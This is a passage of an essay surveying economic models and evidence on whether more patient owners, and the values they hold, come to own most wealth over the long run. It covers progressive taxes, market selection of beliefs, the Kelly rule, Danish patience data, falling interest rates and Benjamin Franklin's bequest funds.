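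For value systems, the most important assumption about preferences may be that heirs want what the founders wanted. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, which drops this assumption, each person has a fixed chance of dying in any period, and a descendant then inherits the fortune but draws a new discount rate at random. Patient people accumulate wealth and may retire on their investments, while impatient people run down what they inherited, but no family stays patient forever. Andolfatto and Redekop prove that, at given wages and interest rates, the distribution of wealth settles into one stable pattern from any starting point, provided that the draw produces some people who accumulate and some who don't.

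Suppose a founder who discounts at 1% competes with one who discounts at 3%, both with a curvature of 1. Over a thirty-year generation, the patient founder's fortune grows by a factor of about 1.8 relative to the other. If the heirs keep the same discount rates, the factor reaches about 360 after ten generations. If a coin toss instead sets each heir's rate at 1% or 3%, the rival's heir is as likely to make up the loss as to fall further behind. A fortune can then last for centuries without serving any one set of aims for much longer than a lifetime.

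### Taxes, large owners and newcomers

Under a progressive tax, the marginal rate, which applies to each additional unit of income, rises with income. According to Suen, Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997 that adding such a tax to Becker's model prevents the most patient households from ending up with all the wealth. Each household then compares its discount rate with its after-tax return, which is lower for richer households. At an interest rate of 5%, a household that discounts at 1% keeps saving until its marginal tax rate reaches 80%, while one that discounts at 3% stops at 40%. A flat tax would not have this effect, because it lowers everyone's return equally and the interest rate adjusts until only the most patient household is willing to hold capital.

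The tax must also be steep enough to offset the gap in patience. Suppose the first slice of capital income is tax-free. A household that discounts at 3% will hold capital only if the interest rate is at least 3%. A household that discounts at 1% will save until the interest rate falls below 3%, unless its after-tax return on the last unit of savings is less than 1%. Preventing this requires a top tax rate of more than two thirds. If the discount rates were 2.5% and 3%, a top rate of about 17% would be enough.

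Households in Becker's model ignore their own effect on the interest rate. This makes sense while each household is small, but one that owned most of the capital would notice that saving more lowers the return on all the capital it already owns. Suen cites Gerhard Sorger's 2002 finding that Becker's result doesn't extend to owners who take this effect into account.

How much the others gain again depends on the gap in patience. Suppose two households do equal work, capital earns a third of output, and each household takes the other's holdings as given but accounts for how its own saving affects interest and wages. If they discount at 2% and 3%, the more patient household stops saving when it has 80% of the capital, and the interest rate settles at 2.5%. If they discount at 1% and 3%, the more patient household still ends up with all the capital, although it stops saving at an interest rate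 of 1.5% instead of 1%. A large owner's decision to save less therefore lets other households keep capital only if they are nearly as patient.

In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) model a growing population in which newcomers arrive without capital and existing households ignore them when deciding how much to save. They prove that, if curvature is constant and capital and labour can substitute for each other, the economy has exactly one steady state, measured per head. In that state, either the most patient own all the capital or less patient people own some too.

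Becker's saving rule explains the difference between the two cases. Patient newcomers start with no wealth and build it up only if the interest rate is above their discount rate. Population growth therefore keeps the interest rate above the lowest discount rate. The next most patient group also saves if the interest rate is above its own discount rate. Otherwise, that group never saves and the most patient own everything.

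However, newcomers can't raise the interest rate very far. If the spending of the patient households already present grew faster than the population, it would eventually exceed the output of the whole economy. Without technical progress, (r − ρ) / θ for the most patient households therefore can't exceed the rate of population growth. With a curvature of 1 and a population growing 1% a year, the interest rate can be at most one percentage point above the lowest discount rate. If that lowest rate is 1%, people who discount at 1.5% may keep some capital, but people who discount at 3% will not.

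Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first case to the second, probably because all three raise the return to savers. Debt gives savers another asset to hold, a wage tax makes capital scarcer by leaving newcomers less to save, and a subsidy adds to the return directly. Policies that seem to favour the owners of capital can therefore increase the number of people who own it.

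### Preferences, markets and law

The table sorts the assumptions by what would have to be different for the result to change.

| Concerns | Standard assumption | Alternative | Effect on the less patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Discount rates stay fixed | Impatience rises with wealth | They can keep capital |
| Preferences | Wealth is only a means | Owners enjoy having it | They keep some capital |
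| Preferences | Heirs share the founder's patience | Heirs draw a new discount rate | No family stays impatient for ever |
| Markets | Nobody can borrow against wages | Everyone can | Their consumption tends to zero |
| Markets | Owners ignore their effect on returns | Large owners hold back | They keep capital if the gap in patience is small |
| Markets | The set of owners is fixed | Newcomers arrive without capital | They keep capital if the gap is small |
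| Law | No tax, or a flat one | A steeply progressive tax | They keep capital if the top rate is high enough |
| Law | Natural resources are private | Natural resources are public | Politics decides how fast to use them |

The last row comes from Borissov and Pakhnin's *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (2016), which compares private and public ownership of resources that run out, in an economy where people differ in patience. Under private ownership, the most patient people determine the long-run growth rate. Under public ownership, a government decides how much to extract, and a patient citizen doesn't necessarily have more say in that decision than an impatient one.

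Impatience that rises with consumption protects less patient households only if their rivals' impatience rises in the same way. Suppose a third household, which always discounts at 1%, joins A and B, whose impatience does rise with consumption. The new household will save until the interest rate has fallen to 1%, and at that rate A and B would rather spend their capital than keep it. A single household with a fixed, low discount rate is therefore enough to restore Ramsey's conjecture. Suen's households would keep some of their wealth whatever the new household did, because they value wealth more as they have less of it.

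Rules about borrowing depend partly on law, since courts decide whether a family can sell its descendants' wages. Laws can change much faster than preferences, and the owners restrained by a progressive tax have a strong reason to want it repealed. In these models, wealth gives its owners no influence over taxes or courts, so the models don't show how long a protective law would survive once the patient owned most of the capital.

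## Uncertainty: when beliefs and risk-taking outweigh patience

In most of the models so far, everyone knows what their savings will earn. Real owners have to guess, and those who guess differently buy different assets. If one owner guesses wrong year after year, others gain wealth at that owner's expense, which can outweigh a difference in patience.

### The cost of betting on wrong beliefs

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a market with two possible outcomes in each period, such as heads and tails. Every owner has a curvature of 1. Their discount rate determines what fixed fraction of their wealth they spend, and they use the rest to buy claims that pay out after heads and claims that pay out after tails. An owner who thinks heads has a 60% chance puts 60% of their savings into claims on heads. The price of a claim on heads settles at the average of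 the probabilities that owners give heads, weighted by wealth.

Suppose the coin is fair, and one owner believes heads has a 60% chance while an equally rich and patient owner knows the truth. The price of heads is then 0.55. After heads, each unit saved has become 0.6 / 0.55, or 1.09, for the mistaken owner and 0.91 for the accurate one. After tails, the figures are 0.89 and 1.11. Whatever the price, heads multiplies the ratio of the mistaken fortune to the accurate one by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. One heads and one tails together multiply it by 0.96, so the mistaken owner falls behind by about 2% per toss on average.

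Relative entropy measures this loss. If p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the probability that an owner gives it, then

relative entropy = the sum, over all outcomes, of p × ln(p / q).

For the mistaken owner, this is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.020. It is zero only for an owner whose beliefs are exactly right, and it rises roughly with the square of the error. The value is 0.005 per toss for an owner who believes the chance of heads is 55%, and 0.087 for one who believes it is 70%.

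Blume and Easley combine beliefs and patience in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy,

where the discount factor is 1 / (1 + ρ). Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With one toss a year, an owner who discounts at 1% and believes in the 60% chance scores −0.0304. An owner who discounts at 3% and knows the coin is fair scores −0.0296. The error has cancelled two percentage points of patience, and the impatient owner wins. The victory is extremely slow, since the typical ratio between their fortunes doubles only every 860 years or so, and luck could hide so small a trend for tens of thousands of years.

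Discounting costs an owner something every year, while a wrong belief does so every time the owner bets on it. If the coin were tossed monthly, the same mistake would cost about 0.24 a year, and no realistic difference in patience could make up for it. If it were tossed once a decade, the cost would be 0.002 a year. Patience can therefore make up for wrong beliefs about questions that are seldom settled, but not for wrong beliefs that owners bet on all the time.

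Luck matters for a long time even when both owners are equally patient. If they start with equal wealth, the mistaken owner will be ahead after 100 tosses whenever more than 55 have landed heads, which happens about one time in seven. After 500 tosses, the chance that the mistaken owner is ahead is about 1%.

The general result requires complete markets, where owners can trade a claim on every possible outcome at every date. It also requires total output to stay within fixed limits. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that if some owners forecast correctly, equally patient owners survive only if they also forecast correctly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in such markets. Curvature has no effect, much as in Becker's steady state.

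*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why complete markets are so harsh on traders with wrong beliefs. A trader who is certain that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads thinks it practically impossible that half of all tosses will be heads in the long run. They will gladly sell everything they would own in that case to get more in the cases they consider possible. If the coin is fair, that case is the one that occurs, and they are left with nothing.

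Among equally patient owners, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth takes over, even if none of them is right, and market prices then reflect that owner's mistakes. A very patient owner can also drive out owners with more accurate beliefs and leave prices permanently wrong. If two owners with different beliefs have exactly the same index, neither wins for good, and their shares never settle. In the coin market, each repeatedly goes from holding nearly everything to holding nearly nothing and back.

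### Owners who learn

Only errors that persist can outweigh a lasting difference in patience. Most people would notice after a few hundred tosses that the coin was fair. An owner might start out thinking every possible bias equally likely and update correctly after each toss. If half the tosses land heads, this learner falls behind an owner who knew the coin was fair by a factor of about 8 after 100 tosses and 25 after 1,000. The loss keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If the learner discounts at 1% and the other owner at 3%, the learner's greater patience is worth a factor of about 7 after 100 years and more than 300 million after 1,000.

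Blume and Easley found that slow learning can also ruin an owner who is as patient as the others. Two owners may both eventually learn the truth, but the one with more unknown quantities to estimate takes longer, and that owner's share of their combined wealth shrinks toward zero.

Even owners who try to learn may keep making errors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) models competition between investors who update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and investors who use cruder algorithms that aim only to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. A Bayesian who considers a limited list of possibilities drives out the other investors if the list includes the true probabilities. But if every possibility on the list is even slightly wrong, or the Bayesian makes small random mistakes in updating,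 the investors with cruder algorithms win instead. A single change in the world can also be very costly to a Bayesian who has almost ruled out the possibility that has now become true, so Easley and colleagues suggest never letting the weight on any possibility fall too low.

This matters for value systems because many include beliefs about how the world works. A church or political movement may be unable to revise such a belief without giving up part of its creed. If it bets its endowment on a mistaken belief, it has to be patient enough to make up for the error every time.

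An owner with inaccurate beliefs could instead keep them and copy the market. In the coin example, an owner who puts 55% of their savings into heads when the price is 0.55, and the rest into tails, earns exactly what the market as a whole earns, whichever way the coin lands. If this owner also spends less than average, their share of wealth will rise. Copying the market can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs, though not for impatience.

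Copying the market means taking on a normal share of its risks, which very cautious owners may refuse to do. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on owners who dislike unknown odds so much that they plan for the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, these owners can avoid betting and survive. If it does face risk, and the true odds lie inside the range they consider possible and not at its edge, they vanish when competing with ordinary owners who know the true odds.

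### Growth, curvature and speed

The survival index changes when the economy grows. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, proved that an investor survives only by having the lowest value of a different index, which one can write as

discount rate + curvature × growth rate + cost of errors.

The growth rate here is the economy's typical yearly growth. The first two terms, which come from the growth formula, give the interest rate at which an owner's fortune would grow as fast as the economy. Owners whose fortunes would outgrow the economy at the current interest rate push that rate down as they accumulate wealth, until only the owner with the lowest index can keep up.

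In an earlier example, owner A discounted at 1% with a curvature of 3, and owner B discounted at 3% with a curvature of 1. If the economy doesn't grow, A's index is 1% and B's is 3%, so A wins. At 1% growth they tie at 4%, and at 2% growth B wins with 5% against A's 7%. If the economy grew by 20% a year, A's index would be 61% and B's would be 23%. B could then believe that a fair coin lands heads 86% of the time, bet on it every year, and still end up with nearly all of the wealth, even though A is more patient and perfectly accurate. Yan concludes that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong to dominate.

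Low curvature helps in a growing economy only if owners care about the absolute level of their consumption. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) studies people who judge their consumption against a standard set by others. If that standard matters enough to them, the most risk-averse survive instead.

Yan also found, using realistic numbers, that selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow". A formula in Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, shows why. When two investors have the same preferences, the typical yearly loss of the mistaken one relative to the accurate one is

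(error in forecast growth / volatility of growth)² / (2 × curvature).

If growth varies by about five percentage points from year to year and curvature is 1, the consumption of an investor who overestimates growth by one point falls 2% a year relative to an accurate investor's, halving every 35 years. At a curvature of 4, people bet more cautiously, so the ratio halves only every 139 years, or every 555 years if the error is half a point. Alternating between optimism and pessimism doesn't help, because the loss depends on the squared errors, which can't cancel out. In Majumdar's model, a mistaken investor survives only if the squared errors add up to a finite total, as they might for someone who learns quickly enough.

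### When wrong beliefs survive

In an incomplete market, owners can't bet on everything they disagree about, so accurate owners may have no way to profit from a rival's mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient people save by buying the same asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one of them always expects it to triple. Their curvature is a half, so expecting a higher return makes the optimist save more. The accurate owner's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods. If the two could also trade claims on what the asset will pay, the accurate owner would profit by betting against the optimist.

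Patient owners can also lose out when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley cite Beker and Chattopadhyay's example of a patient owner with correct beliefs who is driven out. They also report Sandroni's observation that owners with accurate beliefs and a curvature of 1 still have an advantage in such markets. Incomplete markets matter for forecasts over centuries because few contracts run that long, and owners who disagree about the distant future usually can't bet on it directly.

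Wrong beliefs can survive even in complete markets if owners' preferences differ from those in the models above. In all those models, curvature determines both how much risk an owner takes and how readily they postpone consumption when returns are high. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) separates the two, so an owner can dislike risk but still save much more when they expect a high return.

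When an owner with mistaken beliefs becomes poor, the accurate owner's beliefs set prices, and the mistaken owner sees bargains. The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's article, show how this can help the mistaken owner recover. Suppose the mistake would reduce an owner's growth by 2 percentage points a year at a curvature of 1, through bets that don't affect the size of the economy. An owner who is five times as averse to risk makes bets a fifth as large and loses only 0.08 points a year. This owner wrongly thinks the bets are worth an extra 0.4% a year. If each extra point of expected return makes them save another 0.5% of their wealth, they save an extra 0.2% and outgrow the accurate owner by 0.12 points a year. Once the mistaken owner is rich, their beliefs set prices, and the accurate owner sees bargains. Borovička's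 2013 draft describes the poorer owner as able to "outsave" extinction.

Both owners can survive in this way only if they dislike risk strongly compared with how much they dislike postponing consumption. In the opposite case, either owner may end up with everything, and which one can depend on luck. If both are very averse to risk and the economy is risky, the more optimistic owner wins even if their beliefs are less accurate, because they hold more of the assets that pay a premium for risk.

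Borovička finds that owners with mistaken beliefs survive or dominate over a broad range of plausible preferences, so economists can't assume that markets eliminate such owners. But the gain in the example is only 0.12% a year, which would offset a difference in discount rates of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Larger errors could offset a larger difference because they make the apparent bargains larger.

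### The Kelly rule

Owners who agree about the odds can still bet different amounts. An investor who follows the Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each year's gain or loss multiplies a fortune by some factor, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average logarithm of these factors determines the fortune's long-run growth rate.

The table shows how the size of a bet affects someone who stakes the same fraction of their wealth on heads at every toss of a coin. The coin really lands heads 60% of the time, and the bet pays even money.

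| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth per toss | Typical long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Loses everything at the first tails |

The Kelly stake is 20%. Someone who stakes 40% has twice the expected gain but will almost certainly become poor if they keep betting. A few extremely lucky runs account for the high average.

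According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and at least some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, those people will almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Sandroni cites a similar theorem that Blume and Easley proved in 1992. This is consistent with the finding that curvature doesn't affect survival in complete markets without growth, because people in that setting can save at different rates. Under standard preferences, people who invest more boldly than the Kelly rule lose growth to volatility, but they expect higher returns and so save more. More cautious people lose less on their bets and save less. QuantEcon explains that these effects together leave only the accuracy of beliefs to decide the outcome. If everyone has to save at the same rate, bold investors can't make up for their losses by saving more.

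Patience doesn't lead people to follow the Kelly rule, because in QuantEcon's formulas how owners invest depends on their risk aversion, not their discount rate. The rule also doesn't help a small fortune catch up with a large one that follows it too, since both grow at the same typical rate. Trammell and Patel therefore advise people who are not yet among the richest to take unusual risks, although most will go bust, and to follow the rule closely only once they reach the top. They also say the rule is optimal only in the sense that it maximises expected log wealth, and Easley and colleagues mention a long-standing controversy over whether people who also consume their wealth should follow it. Trammell and Patel expect AI to give everyone with the same budget equally good investment advice. If so, differences in skill would matter less, but owners would still have to decide how much risk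 to take.

### Linear values and bolder bets

An owner with linear values wants the highest expected wealth, so they would stake everything on every toss of the biased coin. After ten tosses, they would have a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times their original fortune and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Their expected wealth would have grown sixfold, so by their own values they chose well. But someone forecasting which values will direct the future should expect this owner to have lost everything.

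Many such owners together would not last much longer. If a million of them each bet on a separate coin, only about one would have any money left after 27 tosses. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that reckless investors can survive as a group because a lucky few grow so rich. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many investors. In any finite group, the lucky few eventually run out of luck too. The million owners would do far better if they shared their winnings equally after every toss. Each would then get nearly 20% growth per toss with little risk. But sharing doesn't protect a movement against risks that hit all its members at once, such as a war or a general crash.

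Linear owners do better when the only risks available are those of the economy itself, because they can't take on more risk than the economy contains. Suppose everyone has accurate beliefs, is equally patient and can trade every claim. The linear owner will insure the others, who get a fixed level of consumption whenever the economy produces enough. The linear owner gets the remainder, which is nothing in bad times and nearly everything once the economy is large. In a growing economy, linear values can win even with somewhat less patience. At 2% growth, a linear owner with a discount rate of 2.5% has an index of 2.5% and beats someone with a curvature of 1 and a discount rate of 1%, whose index is 3%. However, a linear owner whose discount rate is below the growth rate would postpone spending forever.

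The prospects of linear values therefore depend on which bets are available. If some technology could double or destroy any amount of capital at favourable odds, linear owners would keep using it until they were ruined. If they can only buy risks from more cautious owners, they may inherit most of a growing economy.

They would also have less reason to be reckless if total resources were finite. Suppose a linear owner starts with 1% of everything, doesn't discount, has no deadline, and can always find someone to bet against them on the biased coin. If they stake everything each time, they have less than a 5% chance of winning the six tosses in a row they need to hold more than half of all resources. If they stake 20% each time, they will almost certainly get as close as they like to owning everything, after about 230 tosses on average. A patient linear owner should therefore follow something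 close to the Kelly rule, while one who discounts steeply has more reason to gamble than to wait for 230 tosses.

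## Patience and wealth in the record so far

In the earlier example, the patient owner, with a discount rate of 1%, needed centuries to overtake the impatient one, with a rate of 3%. Over 15 years, the same difference in rates would raise the ratio of the patient fortune to the impatient one by only about 35%. An effect of that size is easy to miss among people who also differ in pay, luck and their parents' wealth. To look for it, economists need a measure of patience that doesn't depend on how much people have already saved.

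### What patient Danes own

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues got such a measure by paying people to wait. In February 2015 they ran an online experiment with 3,620 Danes born between 1973 and 1983, about 13% of those invited. Participants divided ten blocks of points, worth real money, between a payment in 8 weeks and one in 16 weeks. Each postponed block earned 5% to 25% interest, depending on the task. A person's patience score was the average fraction of blocks they postponed over five such tasks. The researchers then matched the scores with official records of each person's property, deposits, shares and debts.

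In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked about 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth within their age group than the least patient third. The difference between the lowest and highest possible patience scores was associated with a wealth difference of 11.4 percentiles, or 215,000 kroner (about $33,000), which is roughly half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did, and about half as well as parents' wealth.

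Patient people also tend to study longer and earn more by age 40, so they could be richer without saving a larger share of their income. Epper and colleagues therefore added 70 controls for schooling, grades, income, wealth at 18, parents' wealth, attitudes to risk and family circumstances. The difference in wealth fell from 11.4 percentiles to 8.5. Because nobody can assign patience to people at random, they call this suggestive evidence that saving drives the result.

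Some of their other findings fit that explanation. The gap in wealth widened gradually between the ages of 18 and 40. Among people with less than a month's income in ready money, patience made no clear difference, much as in Becker's model, where impatient households that have run out of savings have nothing left to draw down. Wealth might also make people patient, but an older survey suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In that survey, 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 answered questions about their time preferences, and their answers still predicted their wealth some thirty years later.

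Still, patience alone explains only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. Adding all the controls raises this to 8%, so the study leaves most of the differences in wealth among middle-aged Danes unexplained. A small effect can determine the long-run outcome if it always works in the same direction and larger effects cancel out, but 15 years of records can't show whether that happens.

The experiment also can't supply a discount rate for the growth formula. Participants' choices implied average rates of 39% to 51% a year, and an owner with a curvature of 1 who discounted at 40% would spend 40% of their wealth every year. The scores are better evidence of who is more patient than of how much more patient they are. The choices also involved eight-week delays, so they may reveal little about how someone would treat the next century.

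### Patience or better returns?

There is good evidence that rich people save a larger share of their income. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes reported this in 2004 for Americans with higher lifetime incomes, and Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found in 2016 that saving rates also rise with wealth. But the rich need not be more patient. By Ramsey's formula, an owner with a discount rate of 3% and a utility curvature of 2 saves 20% of income at a return of 5% and 35% at a return of 10%. Someone with access to better investments will therefore save a larger share of income without caring more about the future.

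Wealth data alone can't show whether a fortune came from patience or from higher returns, because in the growth formula an extra percentage point of annual return has the same effect as a discount rate one point lower. Toda (2017), in *Wealth Distribution with Random Discount Factors*, accepts this and notes that the varying patience in such models may stand for differences in financial skill or entrepreneurship.

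Models of this kind became popular after Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published one in 1998. According to Toda, they found that a model produces too little wealth inequality if people differ only in their luck with earnings. It produced enough inequality when they also let discount factors change at random, as if children inherited their parents' patience imperfectly. Epper and colleagues cite later models that match real wealth distributions much better when they include even small differences in patience.

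In Toda's model, patience can explain the very rich only if it hardly ever changes. Economists describe the top of a wealth distribution by its Pareto exponent, α, where the share of people who own at least w is roughly proportional to 1 / w^α. A typical real value is 1.5, which means that people with at least $10 million outnumber those with at least $100 million by about 32 to 1. In Toda's numerical example, raising the persistence of patience from 0.9 to 0.995, on a scale where 1 is permanent, lowers the exponent from 31, where there are practically no great fortunes, to 1.5. Toda also has to assume that people die and that newcomers all start with the same wealth, because otherwise the distribution would keep spreading out forever.

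Differences in returns can explain the distribution too, but they run into a similar problem. Benhabib, Bisin and Fernholz (2020), in *Heterogeneous Dynasties and Long-Run Mobility*, found that a model in which returns vary by luck reproduces wealth inequality but not how long families stay rich. They cite research on rare English surnames that found wealth persisting across five generations between 1858 and 2012, and a study of Florence that linked families' wealth in 2011 to that of their ancestors in 1427. To match such evidence, they let some dynasties' wealth grow permanently faster than others'. They don't say why it does, but they mention explanations from other work, including abilities, connections and preferences. Patience is a preference, so it could be part of the explanation.

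The fast-growing dynasties in this model spend more time near the top but never take over, because Benhabib and colleagues require that no group at the top outgrow the economy on average. In the ordinary version of the model, wages ensure this, because they add a lot to a small fortune and hardly anything to a large one. Since the model rules out a takeover from the start, its good fit with the data isn't evidence against Ramsey's conjecture.

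The Danish records allow a more direct comparison. Among people with adequate ready money, the most patient ranked 11.1 percentiles above the least patient in wealth after the usual controls. When Epper and colleagues also controlled for the interest rates people faced, whether they owned shares and what those shares had earned, the difference was still 7.7 percentiles. Better returns therefore don't fully explain the difference, at least among ordinary savers.

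### Have people become more patient?

If patient people have been gaining on everyone else for centuries, lenders should now accept much lower interest than they once did. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2023) cites estimates that the inflation-adjusted global interest rate fell from 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. With a curvature of 1, the interest rate in a steadily growing economy is about the discount rate plus the growth rate. Growth was close to zero until 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. But they fell, so Stefanski and Trew conclude that people's discount rates must have fallen too.

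The paper's model starts in 1300 with 10,000 dynasties that differ in patience. In the model, children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them, and each child inherits its parents' discount rate exactly. Its formulas imply that the average person discounted at about 14% a year in 1300 and 6% in 2000, and will still discount at about 3% in the year 6100. Selection slows because the remaining dynasties are more alike. Selection accounts for 53% to 116% of the fall in interest rates, depending on how one measures the fall. The share can exceed 100% because rising growth was pushing interest rates up.

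The assumption about inheritance is the weakest part. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, had already attacked the historian Gregory Clark's related theory that the industrial revolution happened because thrifty English families had more surviving children. Bowles cites an average correlation of only 0.13 between the personality traits of parents and children. If sons learn a trait from their fathers' example with that correlation, the correlation between grandfathers and grandsons is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.017. If the trait is inherited genetically, the correlation fades more slowly, but it is still only 0.03 between great-grandfathers and great-grandsons.

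This arithmetic is a bigger problem for a patient dynasty than for a slow change in the whole population. A patient man's great-grandchildren will be nearly average in patience. But if the patient people of every generation have more children, and those children are even slightly more patient than average, the population's average can keep rising, though much more slowly than Stefanski and Trew suppose. Stefanski and Trew reply that random errors in inheritance would speed up selection, because the few children who turn out exceptionally patient have large families. They concede that a strong tendency for children to fall back towards the average could cancel this effect. A correlation of 0.13 would imply a very strong tendency of that kind, although they cite studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families that found substantial inheritance of patience in particular.

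Falling interest rates are ambiguous evidence that people have become more patient. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective* puts the fall in real rates at about 0.016 percentage points a year over seven centuries, but the trend doesn't appear in data for the last 150 years alone. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, who estimated the trend in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates* (2022), found no promising causal role for demographic or productivity factors. This weakens the usual rival explanations, but nobody measured patience in 1300. Stefanski and Trew infer it by choosing a starting population that, in their model, becomes as varied in patience as modern experiments and surveys suggest people are today, so their estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

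Patience may also change too quickly for selection to be the main cause. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (Delli Gatti, Grazzini and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in American areas hit harder by the 2008 recession put less effort into teaching their children patience. In the paper's model, patient people do better when more people are impatient, because the extra borrowers push up the interest rate. Parents would then have most reason to teach patience when it is rare, which could slow a takeover by the patient.

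### Where the old fortunes went

A pound invested in 1326 at 5% above inflation, with all the income reinvested, would now be worth about £680 trillion. No fortune is remotely that large. In conversation with Patel, Trammell argued that people who want to accumulate without limit have always existed, but that "dissipation shocks" kept them from taking over the economy. The growth formula can be used to compare the losses from these shocks with a two-point advantage in patience.

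Death can interrupt patient saving because it passes the money to someone who may be less patient. Suppose a family that normally discounts at 1%, with a curvature of 1, has one heir who discounts at 10% and holds the fortune for 30 years. The fortune ends up 93% smaller than it would have been, and the family would need 135 years to make up the loss with a two-point advantage over rival families. Patel thinks the inherited fortunes of the very rich often grow more slowly than the economy, and that longer lives, or trusts that followed a founder's wish to accumulate, would remove much of the problem.

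Dividing an estate among children reduces the wealth of each branch of a family nearly as much. Splitting it between two children every 30 years takes 2.3% a year from each line, slightly more than the whole two-point advantage, unless the children marry people as rich as themselves. The total wealth behind a value system doesn't shrink if every heir keeps its aims, but that becomes less likely as the number of heirs grows.

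A war that destroys 30% of everyone's capital leaves wealth shares unchanged, but a government that seizes estates or refuses to repay its debts takes only from those who own or lend. Rogoff and colleagues identify only two consistent turning points in the history of interest rates, the Black Death and the "Trinity default" of 1557. A fortune with even a 1% chance each year of being lost entirely has only a 13% chance of lasting two centuries.

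The law has also limited how long the dead can control property. The English rule against perpetuities generally required a trust's property to pass to definite owners within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. The merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left a fortune to accumulate through the lives of his sons and grandsons, and Parliament restricted such schemes by an act in 1800. Several American states have since abolished or relaxed the rule against perpetuities.

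Charitable foundations can usually last forever, but most exist to spend their money. If a foundation earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out only the American minimum of 5%, its share of an economy growing by 3% a year halves every 23 years.

Before index funds existed, even owners who wanted to reinvest everything had no easy way to keep pace with the economy. These funds now make it cheap to do so by holding shares in hundreds or thousands of companies in proportion to their size. Patel points out that a small fraction of the economy of a century ago went on to produce most of today's value, so a family that had not invested in that fraction would have stagnated. He guesses that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires if they had been able to invest in an index fund.

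Concentrating a fortune in a few investments slows its typical growth, even for families who choose no worse than average. The typical growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance of that return. This variance penalty is 8 percentage points a year for a single company's shares with a yearly volatility of 40%, and 1.3 points for a broad market with a volatility of 16%. The difference of 6.7 points is more than three times the two-point advantage in patience.

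### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tried to avoid several of these problems by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia instead of to heirs. His will, quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, required the cities to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and the other £31,000 would grow for another century to £4,061,000, which the city and state would share.

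Neither fund reached Franklin's forecast. By 1907 Philadelphia's held $172,350, less than a quarter of the forecast, partly because the apprenticeship system had died out. Most of that money went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so grew by about 4.8% a year until 1990, close to Franklin's 5%, but it had started from less than a third of the sum he planned. Boston gave up on the loans, invested in shares instead, and had $391,000 at the end of its first century.

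In 1990, Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million (Billy Penn, 2023). BenefitsPRO (2017) calculates that Boston missed Franklin's target by nearly 33% and Philadelphia by almost 70%, apparently using the 1990 exchange rate. At the rate the same article uses for the original gift, about $4.50 to the pound, the target was about $18 million, and Boston reached a quarter of it. Over those two centuries, the American economy grew by roughly 5% a year in nominal terms. The two funds together grew by little more than 3% a year, even though nobody was living off them, so their share of the economy fell by more than 95%. This is partly because of the payments Franklin ordered after the first century.

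The funds' growth depended on management as well as time. Boston's fund was five times the size of Philadelphia's in the early 1950s but only about twice the size at the end. BenefitsPRO blames this relative decline on political interference in Boston after the Second World War.

The funds also drifted from Franklin's purpose. Mental Floss reports that Boston's fund lent money to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990. Philadelphia first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism, but a public outcry led a panel to recommend training young people in trades and applied science. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* records a second gift of $850,000, which supported a building campaign that included an IMAX cinema. Franklin's will required the cities and states to spend whatever was left after 200 years, so the compounding would have stopped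 then even if the managers had followed the plan perfectly.

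## What full automation would change

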